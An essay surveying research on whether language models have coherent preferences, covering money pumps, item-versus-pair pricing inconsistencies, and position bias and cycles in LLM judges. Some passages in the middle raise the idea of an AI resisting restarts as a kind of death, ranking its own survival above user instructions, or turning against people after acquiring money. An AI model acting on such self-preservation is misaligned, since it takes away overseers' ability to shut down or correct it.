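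The studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Cycles among three fixed options are uncommon in both the moral and the investment experiments, as Mazeika and colleagues would expect. Models do poorly on stricter tests, which require a whole set of 21 choices or a whole ladder to be free of mistakes, and when layout and wording change. A utility function may therefore summarize a model's choices well without predicting its answer to a slightly different question.

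### Goldstein's argument that cycles are unavoidable

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that better training can't fully solve the problem, because of how language models produce text. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, then either outputs the most likely word or draws one at random. An agent should instead choose the action that best satisfies its desires given its beliefs. Goldstein thinks a system that picks words by their probability can't reliably imitate an agent that chooses this way.

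His example is a model whose probabilities reflect uncertainty about how to rank three actions:

| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

When asked to choose between A and B, the model gives A a probability of 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. It also gives B 0.6 against C, and C 0.6 against A. If it always outputs the likelier answer, it chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. This cycle arises in the same way as a Condorcet cycle, with the model's possible rankings in place of voters. A dealer could then use a money pump on the model.

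If the model draws its answers at random, three independent answers with these probabilities form a cycle 28% of the time. But drawing at random also means that almost any uncertainty will occasionally produce a cycle. Uncertainty between two rankings is enough, because the model may answer one question from the first ranking and the next from the second.

The "never" in Goldstein's title holds only under some assumptions. If a model assigns one ranking a probability above one half and always gives its most likely answer, it will follow that ranking in every pair and have no cycles. Goldstein replies that training discourages such confidence, since a model predicts varied human text better by spreading its probabilities. This is plausible for raw text prediction, but developers then train their models in other ways. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow a nearly risk-neutral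 utility function so closely that it showed no cycles in their tests.

Goldstein also assumes that the probabilities a model gives in different questions all come from one set of probabilities over rankings. The mixture test checks this assumption, and 47 of the 60 moral sets failed it. The 13 that passed also fit a single order, so none of them contained the kind of cycle in his example, and the cycles that real models do form apparently have more complicated causes.

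Goldstein's argument applies most clearly when each question starts a new conversation. Within one conversation, the model's earlier choices are in its context, so it can stay consistent with them, much like an agent that practices resolute choice. Goldstein therefore distinguishes the underlying model, which may have no stable preferences, from the "agent of the context", which could develop some during a conversation and lose them when it ends. An AI agent that keeps a record of its trades would be harder to exploit than the same model without a record.

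A dealer may be able to extract money from a model even without a cycle in its preferences. Suppose the model slightly favors whichever of two similar items is listed first. The dealer can offer to swap X for Y with Y listed first, then swap Y for X with X listed first, and charge a small fee each time. Making the preferences transitive wouldn't stop this unless the model also learned to ignore the order in which items are listed.

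Goldstein also doubts that language models have desires, arguing that token probabilities explain their outputs better than beliefs and desires do. I don't find this convincing. The probabilities show how the model picked a word, but not why that word was likely, and a stable preference might be part of the reason. The evidence on layout and wording is a better reason for doubt, since it suggests that many models have no fixed preferences.

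### Would a transitive model be safer?

Transitive preferences make a model easier to test. If a tester knows that a model ranks 100 outcomes in one strict order, she can work out that order from fewer than 600 of the 4,950 possible pairwise comparisons and predict the rest. But if the order changes with the wording of the questions, her results apply only to the wording she used.

An agent's choices can be predictable without being good. Ajayi and colleagues say that trusting an agent requires its values to be reasonable as well as coherent. A model that always ranked its own survival above its user's instructions could have perfectly transitive preferences. Fine-tuning can also produce an orderly preference for whatever the developer wants. Buchanan and Foster's second version of Llama was much more averse to risk than the nearly risk-neutral one, and its preferences were still transitive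 in 96% of the groups of three tested.

Goldstein suggests that incoherence could even be useful, because if AI systems acquired large amounts of money and turned against people, people could use money pumps to take it back. It seems unwise to rely on this. The systems could keep records of their trades, and criminals could use money pumps to take users' money while the systems were still working for people.

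Unstable preferences may also give an AI agent a reason to resist being restarted. Goldstein points out that an agent whose goals took shape during a long conversation can't expect the next conversation to produce the same goals, so it might treat a restart as a kind of death. An agent whose goals stayed the same across conversations would lose less, because its successor would pursue them too. Stable goals would make restarts safer, but they wouldn't help people who wanted to switch the system off permanently or replace its goals with better ones.

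## Language models standing in for human judges

The models in those experiments answered for themselves, but developers also ask language models to answer for people. Language models now compare chatbot answers in place of human raters, and some shopping assistants ask them how much a user would pay for a flight. Developers then use the replies as training data or fit a utility function to them, as they would with a person's own choices. When the replies contradict each other, the person may have contradictory preferences, or the model may be reporting them inaccurately.

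### Two ways to ask what a flight is worth

In July 2026, Ford and colleagues tested six models on flights, apartments and hotels. They gave each model a short description of a user, such as someone whose main priority is a low fare, and asked two kinds of question:

- Item question: what is the most this user would pay for this item?
- Pair question: given two items with prices, how much would the second price have to change for the user not to mind which one she got?

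They put 300 questions to each model, 15 times each and always in a new conversation, and compared the average answers.

Suppose a user can take a slow flight for $220 or a fast one for $360. The model says she would pay at most $300 for the slow flight and $400 for the fast one. The slow flight is then a bargain by $80 and the fast one by only $40, so the fast flight would have to be $40 cheaper to match it. But when the model gets the pair question, it says the fast flight could cost $30 more. A medium flight gives a third way to work out the same number:

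| Method | Calculation | How much the fast flight's price could rise |
|---|---|---|
| Pair question about slow and fast | | $30 |
| Pair questions about slow and medium, then medium and fast | $20 + $25 | $45 |
| Item questions | ($400 − $360) − ($300 − $220) | −$40 |

The path test compares the top two rows, which differ by $15. The item test compares the top and bottom rows, which differ by $70, or 24% of the average price of the two flights. An assistant that relied on the pair question would book the fast flight, and one that relied on the item questions would book the slow one.

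A test of transitivity wouldn't detect the $15 discrepancy. In the pair questions, medium beats slow, fast beats medium, and fast beats slow, so the ranking is transitive even though the dollar amounts don't add up.

By chance alone, a perfectly consistent model would fail about 5% of these tests. All six models failed the item tests far more often than that. Five also did so on the path tests, but Qwen's 6.2% is about what chance would produce:

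| Model | Failed path tests | Failed item tests | Item tests that clearly reversed the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.1% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39.6% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.2% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6.2% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

A failure means that the two averages differed by more than random variation would usually explain, so the discrepancy can be small. To measure its size, Ford and colleagues looked for the dollar values of the items that best fit all the answers about one user. The typical remaining error was between 1.6% and 6.1% of the average price for flights and apartments, depending on the model, and between 18.9% and 44.9% for hotels. But the hotel questions involved only three kinds of room, so three values had to fit 23 answers, while 19 values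 had to fit 38 answers about flights. Having fewer values to adjust can increase the error, so the models may be no worse at judging hotels.

Qwen's low failure rates are also misleading. Its remaining errors were about as large as the other models' for flights and apartments, and larger than theirs for hotels. Its answers apparently varied so much from one attempt to the next that the tests often couldn't rule out chance.

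When Ford and colleagues split a change in one feature, such as an apartment's size, into smaller steps, every model's average error was larger with eight or 16 steps than with two. GPT-OSS's error rose from 8.3% of the price with two steps to 36.2% with 16. A small bias in the same direction at each step could produce this, though the experiment covered only four such changes.

Passing both tests wouldn't show that a model judges the user's preferences correctly. A model that valued every flight at $300, whatever the user had said about her preferences, could pass both. The study collected no answers from people, so it can't show which kind of question comes closer to what a user wants, or whether people would contradict themselves less. People also give different prices when a question is framed differently. And the tests assume that an extra dollar matters equally at any price, which may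 be false for a renter who is near the limit of her budget.

An assistant can still use the item test in practice. If the two kinds of question lead to different bookings, the assistant should ask the user.

### Cycles in a judge's verdicts

Many benchmarks have a language model pick the better answer between each chatbot and one fixed opponent, then rank the chatbots by how often they win. This assumes that if one chatbot does better than another against that opponent, it would also win when the two are compared directly.

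Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, checked the assumption with 20 chatbots and two judges, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used two measures:

- The share of requests on which the judge's preferences among three chatbots' answers broke transitivity.
- How far the judge's preference in each pair was from the one that a Bradley–Terry model would predict from the other two pairs.

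The prediction can also reveal irregularities milder than cycles. Over all requests, GPT-4 Turbo as judge rated itself and GPT-4o equal, and gave GPT-4o a 68% win rate against Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 Turbo should then also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. A chatbot's rank can therefore depend on the opponent. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 chatbots in turn as the fixed opponent, only 20% of the chatbots kept the same place in every ranking.

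When GPT-4 Turbo judged answers from three chatbots, its preferences were intransitive on about 4% of requests if the chatbots differed clearly in quality, and on 8.5% if they were close. GPT-3.5 Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 21% to 23% of requests in both cases. Position bias explains much of the difference between the judges. Swapping the order of two answers changed at least one of GPT-3.5 Turbo's three preferences on more than 96% of requests, but changed GPT-4 Turbo's preferences much less often. Some of GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were intransitive even on requests where swapping changed nothing, so position bias can't be the only cause.

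Both judges are old models. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 newer models on 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy version, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six.

| Judge | Pairs with inconsistent verdicts after a swap, easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
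| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% |

The last row isn't a fair comparison, because each model judged both orders but different people saw each one. That row therefore includes disagreement between people.

Feng and colleagues also counted how many of the 30 verdicts on each question would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard version, the average was 4.08. A quarter of its 15 pairs, or 3.75, had inconsistent verdicts when the order was swapped, and each of those pairs needs at least one change. Position effects and random variation within pairs therefore account for over 90% of the total. But this count may miss some cycles, because each inconsistent pair can be resolved in whichever direction fits the ranking.

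A still newer paper, *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026), found almost no full cycles. Six small judges, including GPT-5.4 mini and nano, compared 200 school texts by how easy they were to understand and 200 student essays by quality. A pair counted as a tie if swapping the order of the texts changed the verdict. For every judge, 0.0% of sets of three texts formed a full cycle. The usual violation was the coffee drinker's, in which A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C don't tie. It occurred in 3.6% to 29.3% of sets. Counting inconsistent verdicts as ties hides weak cycles that Xu and colleagues would have counted, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

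### How much consistency says about accuracy

Inconsistent verdicts on nearly equal texts may do little harm to a ranking. Brocai and Becker found that Gemma 3 4B gave the same verdict whichever text came first for only 22% of pairs of school texts, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4 nano. Yet the two models' rankings matched the teachers' ranking about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. GPT-5.4 mini was about as consistent as nano, but its ranking was much better, with a correlation of 0.83. A model's consistency on the quarter of pairs that people had rated furthest apart did predict how accurate its ranking was.

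Feng and colleagues found a closer link between inconsistency and error, with a correlation of 0.89 across judges on 599 questions with known preferred answers. But they scored verdicts one pair at a time, so mistakes about close pairs counted in full. In a ranking, many of these mistakes average out, so a developer who wants a leaderboard can tolerate inconsistency that would be a problem in training, where a judge often has to choose between similar answers from a single chatbot.

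A judge can also be consistently wrong. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges from four older families of open models and found all four favored answers from their own family, by between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points. Swapping the order of the answers doesn't remove this kind of bias, which needn't produce cycles in the judge's preferences. The same judges reversed their verdict in 55.4% of swapped pairs. Coin tosses would reverse 50%, so position must have had a systematic effect.

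A low number of cycles also doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had three small models decide which of two homeless households, or which of two emergency patients, should get help first. Llama produced the fewest cycles in all four datasets, but Qwen's rankings changed least when the researchers drew a new sample of comparisons. If a hospital chose Llama over Qwen because it produced fewer cycles, a patient's place in the queue would depend more on which pairs of patients happened to be compared.

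### Repairs and what they assume

The simplest repair is to ask the judge about each pair in both orders and combine the results. Developers often record a tie when the two verdicts differ, but this discards information. Suppose a judge gives answer X a 90% chance of being better when X comes first, and 40% when Y comes first. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) adds the probabilities for each answer, and X wins by 1.3 to 0.7. With GPT-4o as judge, this method cut the share of groups of four answers containing a violation from 11.7% to 2.8%, and raised agreement with human-checked verdicts from 78.7% to 81.5%.

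Most of the violations had involved ties, so having fewer ties was bound to reduce them. The method assumes that position shifts the probabilities by similar amounts in both orders. It also counts a slight preference as a win, which is a mistake if the answers are equally good or can't be ranked. And it can't correct a judge that responds to little except position. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-3.5 Turbo's preferences over both orders, many came out near 50%.

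A tournament makes a ranking less dependent on any one opponent, though it doesn't change the verdicts. Xu and colleagues had all 20 chatbots face each other and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the results. After a correction for answer length, the ranking's correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.950 to 0.964. Adding a chatbot to a leaderboard of 20 this way takes 19 matches, but they designed a version that picks opponents of similar strength and needs only five. A tournament relies on one score being an adequate summary of each chatbot, and its ranking still depends on which chatbots take part.

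Judges are sometimes inconsistent because they apply different criteria to different pairs of answers. Feng and colleagues had judges write down criteria once for each question and use them for every pair, which reduced inconsistent verdicts by 16.1%. This helps only if the criteria are good, since a judge that always picked the longer answer would also be consistent.

Training can also make a judge more consistent without making its verdicts better. Feng and colleagues compared six judges trained on preference data with the models they were built from. Five had become more consistent on the hard questions, and in one of them the share of inconsistent pairs fell from 81.5% to 52.8%. The sixth became less consistent, perhaps because it had learned biases in its training data. A developer could also reward a judge for giving the same verdict whichever order the answers appear in, but would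 then need human verdicts to check that the judge hadn't just learned a simple rule such as preferring the longer answer.

### Deleting cycles from the training data

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, tried to remove the problem before training. They had a large model, Qwen2.5-Max, compare answers from 14 chatbots in both orders, and planned to train a smaller judge on its verdicts. First they filtered the verdicts for each question:

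1. Draw an arrow from the losing answer to the winning one, or arrows both ways if swapping changed the verdict.
2. Find every group of answers in which the arrows lead from each answer to all the others.
3. Rank the answers in each group by their number of wins, and treat equal numbers as ties.
4. Delete the verdicts that disagree with the result.

This removed about a fifth of the data. When the smaller judge trained on the rest, the share of answers in groups with a transitivity violation fell from 64.3% to 50.5%. Deleting a fifth of the data at random had no comparable effect.

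These percentages make the inconsistency look worse than it is. A single violation can put many answers in a group, and ties count as arrows in both directions, so the coffee drinker's pattern is enough to create such a group. The judge's agreement with people rose from 66.5% to 67.1%, much less than its consistency did.

Whether the filter deletes mistakes depends on why the cycle arose, and Yu and colleagues describe two causes. Sometimes the answers are too similar for the judge to tell apart, and deleting those verdicts loses little. In other cases, three answers are good in different ways, such as rigor, detail and vividness, so the judge's verdicts form a cycle like the one among the three flats. If the three answers have equal numbers of wins, the filter treats them as tied. It then deletes all the verdicts, because the judge had to name a winner each time and could not record a tie.

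Those deleted verdicts reflected a conflict between criteria that somebody still has to weigh, not random errors. Relevance judgments in search can also be intransitive, according to *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025), because a document may be relevant to a question in several valid ways.

The verdicts in this experiment all came from one language model, so the filter didn't delete any person's opinion. If the filter were applied to human labels, it could remove a Condorcet cycle among groups of raters who each have a transitive ranking. The reported gain in agreement wouldn't reveal this loss, because Yu and colleagues compared the judge with the majority of human annotators, and a judge can agree with the majority more often while ignoring everyone else.

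Before deleting cyclic comparisons, a developer can use HodgeRank to measure how much of the data is cyclic, then repeat the comparisons with the answers swapped and the question reworded. Cycles that disappear were probably the model's errors. For cycles that persist, the developer can ask for a separate verdict on each criterion, or check whether each group of raters has its own consistent ranking. If a cycle appears only when the criteria or groups are combined, deleting it would remove a real disagreement, and the developer should send those comparisons to people.
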